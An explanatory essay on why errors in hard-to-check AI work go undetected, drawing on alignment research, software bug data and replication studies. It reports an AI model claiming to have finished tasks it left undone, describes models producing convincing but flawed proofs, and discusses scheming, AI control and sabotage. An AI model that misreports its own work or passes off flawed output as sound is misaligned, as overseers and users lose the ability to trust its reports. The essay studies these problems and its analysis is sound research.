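# Undetected errors in AI work that people cannot easily check

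## What counts as an undetected error, and what makes AI work hard to check?

AI models now write software, review research literature and draft plans for companies, and some of that work is wrong. Suppose a model writes a program to total a firm's invoices. A programmer runs it on a batch with a known total, gets a different number and sends the program back. Now suppose the same model writes a memo advising the firm to start selling in Brazil. The figures are right and the prose is clear, but the central inference, that sales in Portugal show what Brazilians will buy, is wrong. The firm has no test for that inference. The directors read the memo, find it sensible and act on it.

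An undetected error is a mistake in AI work that gets through every check made before somebody uses the work. The mistake in the memo is one example. Whether a mistake counts depends partly on the checking, so the memo's mistake would not have counted if the firm had hired a specialist on Brazil who spotted it in time. Without the test, the bug in the invoice program would have been an undetected error too. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong outputs that checking catches, the undetected error rate is e(1 − d).

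### Errors without hostile intent

Other terms describe why a model goes wrong, whether or not anyone notices. A capability failure happens because the model cannot do the task; perhaps it knows too little about Brazilian shoppers. Misalignment means the model pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a more specific term, scheming, for an AI agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

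An undetected error does not require misalignment or scheming, because it is defined by the work and the checks on it, not by motive. A model, like an honest human consultant, can do its best to give the firm good advice, misjudge Brazil, and produce a memo whose readers can't spot the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues make this distinction for AI agents that do safety research. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent, as well as cases where researchers look for a solution, fail, and know they have failed. The remaining case is work that looks compelling but contains a critical mistake, so people believe they have succeeded when they have not.

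Actual cases can be harder to classify than the definitions suggest. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving large, loosely specified tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The model fairly consistently left parts undone and said it had finished. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically say immediately that it had not. Inability alone is therefore hard to accept as the explanation, since the model could report correctly on its own work. Greenblatt does not think it was intentional sabotage either, and calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects this tendency comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, and classes it as misalignment, but grants that for many of the examples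 it is unclear how much is an alignment problem and how much a capability problem. The distinction may not matter to a reader misled by the output, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. Making the model more capable would fix an inability, but if the model is seeking apparent success, it might only get better at looking successful.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, has long been interested in tasks where the people training a model don't have the right answers. In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described "fuzzy" tasks, which might have no single correct answer. His examples included judging which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a human came to harm somewhere in a long record of an agent's actions.

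Leike later described a spectrum of tasks from crisp to fuzzy, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. As tasks get fuzzier, it becomes harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task.

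A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet nearly everyone can tell. The problem is a narrower class that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Reviewers who compare notes will find most of their random slips, but not a systematic error such as a mistaken assumption they all share. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves to travel through. Asking more physicists with the same training would probably have confirmed the belief. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

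Most real jobs have both crisp and fuzzy parts. In automated red teaming, one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Software can run the whole process, but the probing agent still has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. *benchmarking real work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that tasks can be fuzzy in two ways: the goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but whether the work achieved it is hard to check. The effort of checking therefore has to be considered separately from the clarity of the goal.

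### When checking costs more than producing

Whether work is easier to check than to do depends on the task, as the AI researcher Jason Wei shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, because a person more or less has to add them again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a population. In a more extreme case from mathematics, anyone can write a computer program in a minute, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

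A piece of work can be easy to check in some respects and very hard to check in others, and undetected errors will tend to be in the hard ones. Wei writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. But a layperson can verify only what they can see, and would miss a flaw that exposes private messages or loses one photograph in a million.

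People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem effortless to mark, and a thorough set of test cases lets people check a program without reading it line by line. But someone has to write the key or the tests, and for many tasks people don't know how to do that.

From this Wei derives "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of checking solutions to it. Wei describes verifiability in terms of five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and the checker can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

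Wei measures neither quantity, so "law" and "proportional" are loose words here. The main support is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and benchmarks are a selection of tasks that are easy to grade. Wei says that hard-to-grade benchmarks would struggle to become popular. In *benchmarking real work*, the same selection is a reason for caution, because fuzzy tasks rarely make it into benchmarks and scores may therefore overstate what models can do in long real projects. The direction of Wei's claim is still plausible, and it implies that models should improve fastest on the work where their mistakes are easiest to catch.

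### Why some work resists checking

AI work can be hard to verify for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The mildest is expense. An auditor could find the wrong formula in an enormous spreadsheet by checking every cell, if a firm is willing to pay for it.

Spending more money helps less when the problem is delay. A forecast of next year's sales can be checked against actual sales, but only after the firm has hired staff based on the forecast. Late feedback still helps because people can compare old forecasts with what happened and learn which forecasters to trust. For some work, feedback comes much later. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes a common argument about research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas: even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter until time has passed and its effect on the world is clear.

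Expert disagreement is a different problem, because a firm can pay for five expert opinions and get five answers. Greenblatt emphasizes it in describing tasks that are very hard to check. Greenblatt says these tasks also lack any useful automatic test, may be conceptually confusing, and may be little easier to check than to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some research can be judged by whether a number went up. Normal science is somewhat harder to evaluate, but Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record at it. Conceptual research can often be checked only by people thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak check.

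Experts can also agree, as the physicists did about the aether, when nobody has the correct answer, or "ground truth", to check their opinion against. Leike describes two usual substitutes for ground truth, which are to run the work and see what happens, or to pay a better expert to grade it. But many questions have no observable outcome, and there is no better expert to pay once no human knows more than the model.

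Other outcomes could be observed, but observing them would be too dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish puts nobody at risk, but researchers may learn little from it about how the drug affects patients.

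Four kinds of work show how these obstacles combine. A mathematical proof is hard to check mainly because of the time it takes, since specialists may need months to read a long one. But they share a standard of correctness, and *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) notes that proof assistants such as Lean, software that checks proofs written in a formal language, can verify proofs that a model generates. Parts of a literature review are easy to check, because anyone can click a link to see whether a cited paper exists. But a checker has to repeat the search to find out whether the review omitted papers that contradict it, and specialists may disagree about whether it weighed the evidence fairly.

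A company strategy is hard to check because results take years, people disagree about it, and part of the ground truth is never available. The firm follows only one strategy, so nobody learns what the rejected one would have earned. Firms do get some feedback, and Griffin observes that the value of even a vague task, such as writing a good document on company culture, might eventually show up in profit. A firm can also usually survive a few bad guesses and learn from them.

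An overall safety assessment uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability that a new AI model is safe to deploy. Every obstacle above applies to it. The most direct test would be to release the model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, but this could be catastrophic if the model is powerful enough. Researchers therefore collect indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models, and must then judge how much they can infer from it about the model they plan to release. Bowkis and colleagues classify that judgment as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

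### What models learn from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it on tasks by scoring its attempts. Some of these scores are based on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and say which they prefer. Developers typically train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the main model toward outputs that the second one scores highly. This lets them train for qualities that nobody can define exactly, such as tact, but it relies on raters who can tell good work from bad. Leike said in 2024 that people could usually still do so with replies from ChatGPT and Claude, but expected that to end as models grew more capable. Where raters' judgment is systematically flawed, their approval is poor evidence that the work is correct.

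The other source is an automatic check. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. For code, the program runs tests. No person has to read the attempts, so developers can do this on a huge scale. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks which hard problems outside mathematics and coding programs can grade, and how much training on graded tasks improves performance on other tasks. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) shows not much sign of such improvement in the hardest cases. It reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite a good part of a year's research at Anthropic. Leike did not know why, but the best guess was that extra reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labelled answers. Models do write well,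 and writing is a fuzzy task, but Bowkis and colleagues think training on similar tasks with human feedback or AI self-critique explains this better than training on automatically graded tasks does, since people can judge writing reliably.

Scale means growth in model size, training and computing power, together with the gain in capability that comes with it. Leike's 2024 talk covers experiments on models that differed in size by as much as a factor of ten thousand. The argument that undetected errors will outlast other AI failures is about what happens as scale increases, so it matters which kind of training is growing. Leike recalls that between 2022 and early 2026 pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning became a much bigger part of development. More reinforcement learning against a reliable automatic check gives a model more practice at being right, while more of it against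 human approval gives the model practice at winning approval, which is the same as being right only where people can tell correct work from incorrect work.

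## What is the argument that these errors will outlast other AI failures?

People who think about AI risk often expect commercial pressure to fix incompetence. When an invoice program gives the wrong total, the customer complains or switches to a competitor, so the developer has a good reason to do better with the next model. Misalignment may last longer, because making a model more capable does not correct its aims and may make it better at hiding them. On this view, safety researchers can leave failures of competence to the market and concentrate on misalignment.

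Undetected errors are an exception. The memo about Brazil was a failure of competence, but nobody complained about it, so the developer never learned that there was anything to fix. The case for expecting such errors to last rests on six premises:

1. Much of the valuable work that people want from AI is hard to check.
2. On that work, models often make convincing mistakes instead of failing visibly.
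3. Users and developers correct the mistakes they notice.
4. Training a model toward human approval favours the mistakes that judges miss, because a judge scores a convincing wrong answer as high as a right one, or higher.
5. As models become more capable, their mistakes become rarer, but the remaining ones become more convincing.
6. Some mistakes come to light only by causing a disaster, when it is too late to learn from them.

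Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to make undetected errors persist while developers fix other failures. The premise about training gives a reason to expect these errors to get worse. Without the premise about disasters, the main cost of the errors would be wasted money.

Most of this argument is empirical. Researchers can measure how often models make convincing errors on hard-to-check work, and how that changes as the models improve. The premise about correction is nearly a truism, since nobody can deliberately fix a mistake they don't know about. But developers might remove unseen mistakes by accident. For example, a model that learns more about retail from sales data that people can check may also stop misjudging Brazil. The premise about training is partly logical, because if judges score some wrong answers above right ones, training toward their scores pushes the model toward those wrong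 answers. How often judges do this is an empirical question. The premise about disasters is the hardest to test, because a direct test would require a disaster to happen.

A more capable model makes fewer errors, but those it makes can be harder to detect. These effects push the undetected error rate, e(1 − d), in opposite directions, where e is the error rate and d is the share of errors that checking catches. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, but its mistakes are subtler, so the detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. In 1,000 outputs, the old model made 200 mistakes and checking missed 20 of them. The new model makes 50, and checking still misses 20. Users see the number of mistakes they catch drop from 180 to 30 and reasonably conclude that the model is far better, yet they act on as many bad outputs as before. In general, the undetected error rate falls only if e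 shrinks by a larger factor than 1 − d grows. Undetected errors can therefore outlast other failures without becoming more common, as long as they decline more slowly than the errors people catch.

### Getting what you measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the point about correction in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which attempts helped. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour goals that are easy to measure over ones that aren't.

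People will use measurable proxies for what they care about. A police force might try to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. If it pursues those targets hard enough, it ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people can cope by recognising the problem, choosing a better proxy and banning the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, Christiano argues, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning. People then leave the repairs to trial and error too, which again needs something easy to measure. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

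Christiano describes automated systems that game measures across a whole society, sometimes by manipulating people, which is very different from an honest mistake in a memo. But in both cases, repair works only while somebody can recognise what needs repairing. The scenario is about what happens if people don't solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, though in the discussion below the post, Christiano gives a median expectation that they will.

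Some commenters doubted that things would go that far. Donald Hobson pointed out that if a system learns by trial and error, people would catch it many times before it found a trick they couldn't see. For example, an AI told to reduce crime might lengthen the crime report form. Reported crime would fall, but people would quickly realise why and know what to look for next time. Carl Shulman thought that partial alignment would be unstable, because people would use fairly well-aligned AI to make better-aligned AI and reverse most of the manipulation.

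Hobson's reply is good where people catch most of the tricks, as they would with the longer form. It is weaker for strategy memos, where people may catch few of them. Each patch removes a trick that people can see, so the system may still end up with one they can't, although Hobson expected the remaining harm to be fairly minor.

### Slop, not scheming

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, applied a similar worry to AI companies' own safety work. AI control is the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model deliberately tries to get around them, so it deals mainly with scheming. Wentworth thinks scheming by the first highly useful AI systems, which might be about as capable as people, accounts for a small part of the risk to humanity. In his view, most of the risk comes later, from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the earlier systems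 matter most for whether they help researchers align the later ones.

"Slop" is a derogatory word for low-quality AI output. Wentworth stresses that slop looks fine at first glance. In what he considers the median path to catastrophe, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop. The researchers can't build a superintelligence to test the proposal, because a failed test could kill them, and all their experience is with weaker systems. They conclude that the problem is solved. The company goes ahead, and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late. This story doesn't require any model to have bad goals before the superintelligence arrives.

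Wentworth also describes how some obvious precautions could fail. If the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to supply evidence that it will work, the AI is likely to find arguments that satisfy them before it finds a real solution, because such arguments are easier to find. Someone might also examine the model and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but that wouldn't show that the proposal works.

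The story is plausible, but calling it "median" is Wentworth's judgment, and he gives no calculation for it. He accepts a probability of 2% to 20% that early AI schemes successfully and causes a catastrophe, and argues that the total risk is much higher. Undetected errors account for only some of the remaining risk. Several of Wentworth's variants are ordinary management failures, in which nobody asks the safety team to work on superintelligence, or the team finds a solution but a large organisation implements a simplified version that doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues later made a more detailed case about mistakes in automated alignment research.

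Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations reasonably, but he was not persuaded that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it was clearly worth stopping a scheming AI from escaping or sabotaging research, and he also favoured separate work on getting useful research out of models that aren't scheming. His reply doesn't depend on slop being a small problem. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, and that neither had yet argued it properly.

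Another commenter assigned made-up numbers to the two stages, giving early AI a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk. The chance of getting through both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the second risk from 99% to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The commenter took this as a reason to fund both, which fits Shlegeris's position. But the increase from alignment spending is eighteen times the increase from control spending, so on these numbers Wentworth would be right about which matters more.

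Shlegeris and Wentworth also disagreed about whether asking a model the same question twice would catch its false answers. Shlegeris considered a model that might sometimes lie about a question that would take a person eight hours to answer. He proposed asking for its reasoning, then asking the question again in different words, since a liar would struggle to tell the same false story twice. Wentworth replied that a typical wrong answer contains a subtle mistake that comes naturally to people. Human experts may even share it, and may have rewarded the model in training for agreeing with them. The model could then give the same wrong answer every time. Wentworth claimed only that asking twice would not be enough, not that the problem was very hard to fix.

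### Convincing proofs

Soon afterwards, *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Abram Demski, 2025) described such mistakes in Demski's attempts to use AI for mathematical research. When he asked for a proof, he would get something that looked plausible, but on close reading he would find that one step assumed what was to be proved. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while. Proofs from OpenAI's o1 looked more convincing, and he took longer to find the holes.

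The proofs reached their conclusions by a clever cheat, which surprised Demski. Because models are trained on many valid proofs, Demski had expected a model that couldn't prove something to write mostly valid steps, perhaps with a few slips, and then fail to reach the conclusion, so that anyone could see it had failed. Demski could think of several explanations for the cheating but wasn't sure which was right.

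This is one researcher's experience with two long-outdated models, so it shows only that a newer model's mistakes can be harder to find than an older one's. A colleague predicted that the flaws would soon be too subtle for Demski to find without a team of mathematicians. Demski answered that he could ask the model for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. The directors who received the memo about Brazil couldn't check it this way, because it wasn't a mathematical proof.

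### An AI that tries and fails

In 2026, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, distinguished two reasons an AI might do alignment research badly. It might not try very hard because it is more strongly motivated to appear successful than to succeed, or it might try hard but make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough at the work.

Wei Dai suggested that the mistakes models make while trying to do a task well might be a more serious problem than models not trying, because the mistakes are harder to see. When a model doesn't try, ordinary users notice on fairly easy tasks. Even if developers fix this and their models seem well aligned, the models might still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, and might produce flawed solutions that look good both to people and to the models themselves.

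The argument implies that people would notice misalignment but incompetence would persist, which reverses the usual expectation. Wei Dai raised it only as a possibility, and it fits some kinds of misalignment better than others. A scheming model, for example, could do easy tasks well to hide its misalignment. Misalignment and incompetence may also share a cause. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, blames the apparent misalignment of current models mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. The same grading could teach a model its graders' mistaken assumptions, and the model would then repeat those mistakes even if it were aligned.

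### Is a convincing failure worse than an admitted one?

One commenter on Demski's post thought slop was just another name for AI that doesn't work very well. The commenter argued that building a safe superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence at all, partly because people can use trial and error if they don't need it to be safe. So the commenter expected early AI to fail to solve alignment in time. It might give a convincing wrong answer, answer "I don't know", or be misaligned. The commenter saw no reason to care which of these happened, because people would build superintelligence anyway.

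The commenter also saw an inconsistency in Wentworth's story. If an AI's safety ideas only sound good, its ideas for making AI more powerful should only sound good too, and then there would be no superintelligence to worry about. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a model now and discard it if it doesn't, but the idea's long-term effects are much harder to test. An AI could therefore be very useful for building stronger AI while being unreliable about those effects.

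Demski acknowledged that his position depends to some extent on an admitted failure, such as "I don't know", being much better than a convincing one. It usually is. If the model had reported that it couldn't predict what Brazilians would buy, the directors might have hired a specialist. Suppose two models each fail at 30 tasks out of 100. One flags 25 of its failures, which leaves at most 5 undetected. The other flags none, and checking catches 10, which leaves 20. The models are equally weak, but the second leaves its users with at least 15 more undetected failures, so slop isn't the same as weakness.

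A warning helps only if people act on it. Demski conceded that his case for making AI less sloppy fails if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed. The commenter's reply is therefore strongest where competition is fierce and a company would ignore its own model's warnings, and much weaker for the firm considering Brazil, which has good reason to want such warnings. Another participant imagined an AI that admits it can't solve alignment and advises people to stop scaling up and spend some years on the problem, but thought this unlikely with current systems.

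### Breakthroughs in fields that people can check

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that once AI systems solve old puzzles in physics or biology and make surprising predictions that people can test, everyone will know that they can produce more than slop. The commenter asked whether Wentworth really expected the same systems to produce slop about alignment.

Wentworth argued that hard-to-check problems differ systematically from easy-to-check ones, so it wouldn't be surprising if skill at one failed to carry over to the other. He also thought that training would make this worse, because evaluators have predictable biases where checking is hard, and an answer that appeals to those biases can score higher than a good one. He saw this pattern in 2025, when AI did its most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests and produced more slop on tasks that were harder to check.

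Breakthroughs would still be some evidence, because they would show that a model can do original work, and a model that has learned to question its assumptions in physics might also question them in alignment. How much carries over is an empirical question. Leike's report of little progress on hard fuzzy tasks at Anthropic somewhat supports Wentworth's answer.

Breakthroughs could also make people trust a model where they shouldn't. In the same discussion, Demski compares a model's abilities to ground that ends in a cliff. The model does very well on everything people can easily test, so they assume it will do well a little further out, where it may fail completely. He watched a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a description. The first simple examples seemed like magic, but after a few hours the developer was much less excited and had decided that the tool mainly worked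 well on the sort of example developers try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone finds the problem.

Wentworth also rejected the objection that an AI as good at alignment research as a human expert should know when it is producing slop, as the expert would. A language model might write what an excellent researcher would write when given one prompt, and what a mediocre researcher would write when given another. In the second case it is predicting mediocre text, and nothing makes it consider what a better researcher would have said. Wentworth thought that nothing in training led models to look for such failures in their own work. Developers could try to change this by rewarding a model for pointing out its own mistakes, but they can do that reliably only on tasks where they already know the answer, and the habit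 might not carry over to other tasks.

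## Why does ordinary correction miss errors that nobody sees?

When developers fix the mistakes people notice, they might also fix the ones nobody notices, or they might leave those in place. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose an old AI got 20% of its outputs wrong and checking caught 80% of those errors. A new AI gets only 5% wrong, but checking catches only 20% of its errors. The undetected error rate is e(1 − d), where e is the error rate and d is the share of errors caught, and it is 4% for both.

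A constant rate of undetected errors can still mean many more of them. If a firm used 1,000 outputs a year from the old AI, it acted on 40 bad ones. If the new AI is so quick and cheap that the firm uses 10,000, it acts on 400. The number could be higher still because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people under pressure to review large amounts of AI work quickly are less likely to catch mistakes.

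### Ten rounds of correction

The detection rate can fall even if no mistake becomes subtler. Suppose an AI makes two kinds of error. Visible errors, such as a program that crashes, spoil 10% of its outputs, and checking catches 90% of them. Hidden errors, such as the inference about Brazil in the memo, spoil another 10%, and checking catches 5% of them. In each round of correction, developers eliminate half of what checking catches. That removes 45% of the visible errors but only 2.5% of the hidden ones. After ten rounds, this is what remains:

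- visible errors: 10% × 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.025% of outputs
- hidden errors: 10% × 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 7.8% of outputs

The total error rate has dropped from 20% to about 7.8%, and nearly every remaining error is hidden. In 1,000 outputs at the start, users caught 95 errors and missed 105. By the end, they catch about 4 and miss about 74. Users are as good as ever at spotting each kind of error, but their detection rate has dropped from almost half to about 5% because few easy errors remain.

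*Software Testing Techniques* (Beizer, 1990) describes a "pesticide paradox", in which every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method can't deal with.

### Transfer from visible to hidden errors

So far we have assumed that fixing visible errors does nothing to the hidden ones. This is probably too pessimistic, since developers may remove some hidden errors by accident. We can call this effect transfer and measure it as a fraction of the rate at which visible errors decline. If transfer is 50%, each round removes another 22.5% of the hidden errors, in addition to the 2.5% that developers remove directly. After ten rounds, hidden errors fall to 10% × 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.56% of outputs, a fourteenth of what they would be without transfer.

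| Transfer | Hidden errors after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| −10% | 12.2% |
| 0% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.56% |

Negative transfer means that fixing visible errors creates hidden ones, for example because the AI learns to cover up a problem it can't solve. Better checking can substitute for positive transfer. If reviewers caught 50% of the hidden errors instead of 5%, those errors would also fall to 0.56% with no transfer.

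Even with 50% transfer, about 96% of the errors left after ten rounds are hidden. People therefore can't tell whether an AI's hidden errors are common or have almost disappeared just from knowing that they make up most of the errors that remain.

Much of the dispute about whether scale will solve the problem is about the size of this number. Some people expect training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks to make models better at everything else, which amounts to expecting high transfer. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view, but they doubt it for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The two sides could agree that visible errors will soon be rare and still disagree by a factor of ten or more about how common hidden ones will be.

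Whether improvements transfer to work that is hard to check probably also depends on how companies make them. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, considers several ways companies might overcome the sloppiness and overselling of current models, which hinder their own work on more powerful AI. They could collect better training data for the fairly checkable tasks in that work, or concentrate on whatever is easy to measure, but neither would do much for safety research that is hard to check. Methods for supervising work on which people mostly agree would help with some of that research. General methods for making good behaviour carry over between tasks would probably solve most or all of the problem, as long as the models weren't scheming. A customer might see the same improvement in all of these cases.

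In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on work like Greenblatt's own. But Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check. This forecast that improvements would carry over poorly to the hardest tasks is based mainly on experience with two models.

### What users, buyers and engineers can see

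Different people catch different errors, which a single detection rate doesn't show. Users quickly notice when a program crashes or a reply ignores their question. They are much slower to notice when work only seems to be going well. Greenblatt describes feeling that a project with an AI was making good progress, then realising later that it had gone much less well. By then, a user may not know which output caused the problem, or may not bother to tell the developer.

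Markets depend on what buyers can see. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the customer can't judge, such as many medical treatments and car repairs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard model of such a market. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who gets 1.6 if they don't go to an expert.

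If the experts care only about money and no rule restrains them, theory predicts that they will give everyone the cheap treatment and undercut each other until the price is 3. Customers expect this but still buy, because a 50% chance of gaining 10, minus the price, leaves them with 2 on average, which is more than they would get by not buying. Competition has pushed the price almost down to cost, but half the customers still have their problem. Such a market can look healthy because it has many buyers and low prices, even though the experts have no incentive to do better work.

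People are often more honest than the theory predicts. In Erlei's experiments with human experts and customers, letting customers verify which treatment they had received didn't make the market more efficient, but making experts liable for solving the problem did. The experts in these experiments were tempted to cheat, and each experiment lasted a single round, so nobody could build a reputation. We can learn little from them about how often an honest adviser makes mistakes. Still, liability seems a promising remedy for honest mistakes too, provided that somebody can show the advice was bad. That would be hard for the firm that expanded into Brazil, since disappointing sales could have many other causes.

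Engineers can see more than customers because they build tools to look for errors. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers. The average bug lasted 2.1 years. More than half were found within a year, but 13.5% lasted over five. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations run with unlucky timing, averaged 5.1 years. These figures understate how long bugs last because they leave out the bugs nobody has found.

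In August 2006, a developer fixed a bug that could make the system lock up, but the fix introduced a slow memory leak that lasted until August 2025. This was negative transfer on a small scale, because the fix replaced a visible error with a hidden one. Reproducing the leak took about twenty minutes of running one particular test over and over.

Engineers now find bugs faster, and Qu gives much of the credit to automated testing tools. Of the known bugs introduced in 2018, engineers found 54% within a year. For 2022 the figure is 69%, though it will drop as people discover more of that year's bugs. So better tools can raise detection rates, at least for failures that a tool can recognise, such as crashes and leaks.

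Another advantage of software is that more harmful bugs tend to be easier to find. A bug that crashed every phone would be found and fixed within a day, while many bugs stay hidden because they rarely have any effect. Mistakes in a strategy memo don't follow this pattern. The inference about Brazil can do all its damage the first time the firm acts on it and still go unnoticed.

### How scientists correct each other

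Scientists keep checking claims long after publication, so they can catch errors that every earlier reviewer missed, but this can take a very long time.

Physicists believed in the aether because of a sensible analogy. Waves in the sea need water and sound needs air, so light presumably needed something to travel through as well. *Case Western Reserve University*, the American Physical Society's page about the site of the experiment that tested this belief, explains that if the Earth moves through the aether, light should travel at different speeds in different directions. Albert Michelson looked for the difference in 1881, and again with Edward Morley in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves down arms at right angles and recombined them. The apparatus floated on mercury so that they could turn it, which should have shifted the pattern made by the recombined light. Any shift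 they saw was less than a twentieth of the one they expected.

Even then, many physicists looked for ways to keep the aether, such as supposing that the Earth drags it along. Most had rejected it by the 1920s. The delay wasted some effort, but nobody was relying on the aether for anything dangerous.

Bowkis and colleagues note that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) provides the best-known evidence. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from articles that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation,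 was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, as did about a quarter of those in social psychology.

Many of the original findings were probably wrong, or at least exaggerated. If the effects had been real and as large as reported, around 92% of the replications should have succeeded, so bad luck can't account for most of the failures. A single failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the replicators may have been unlucky or changed a condition that mattered. The originals had passed peer review at some of the field's best journals, and it took seven years and an unusually large effort to discover the problems.

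Finding an error doesn't get rid of it, either. In two studies of psychology papers, most citations continued after a failed replication. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* tracks citations of 98 of the 2008 articles before and after the replications. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that could have been chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimates a somewhat larger effect from 228 papers that failed to replicate. A published failure was associated with 14% fewer citations on average over 14 years, and the decline grew with time.

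There is also little sign that the social sciences quickly stopped producing such findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half replicated, and the success rate didn't change significantly with the year of publication. Most of these papers are too old to fairly test the reforms that followed the 2015 results, such as requiring researchers to state their hypotheses in advance.

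Chemists have sometimes corrected errors much faster. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, Paul von Hippel describes how Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia using nitrogen from the air. He offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks, but Carl Bosch, a junior chemist there, could get only a few drops of ammonia from it. Bosch eventually found that the nitrogen came from a contaminant in Ostwald's iron catalyst. Ostwald complained that BASF had given the job to a know-nothing, but he couldn't make the process work either, and he withdrew his patent application.

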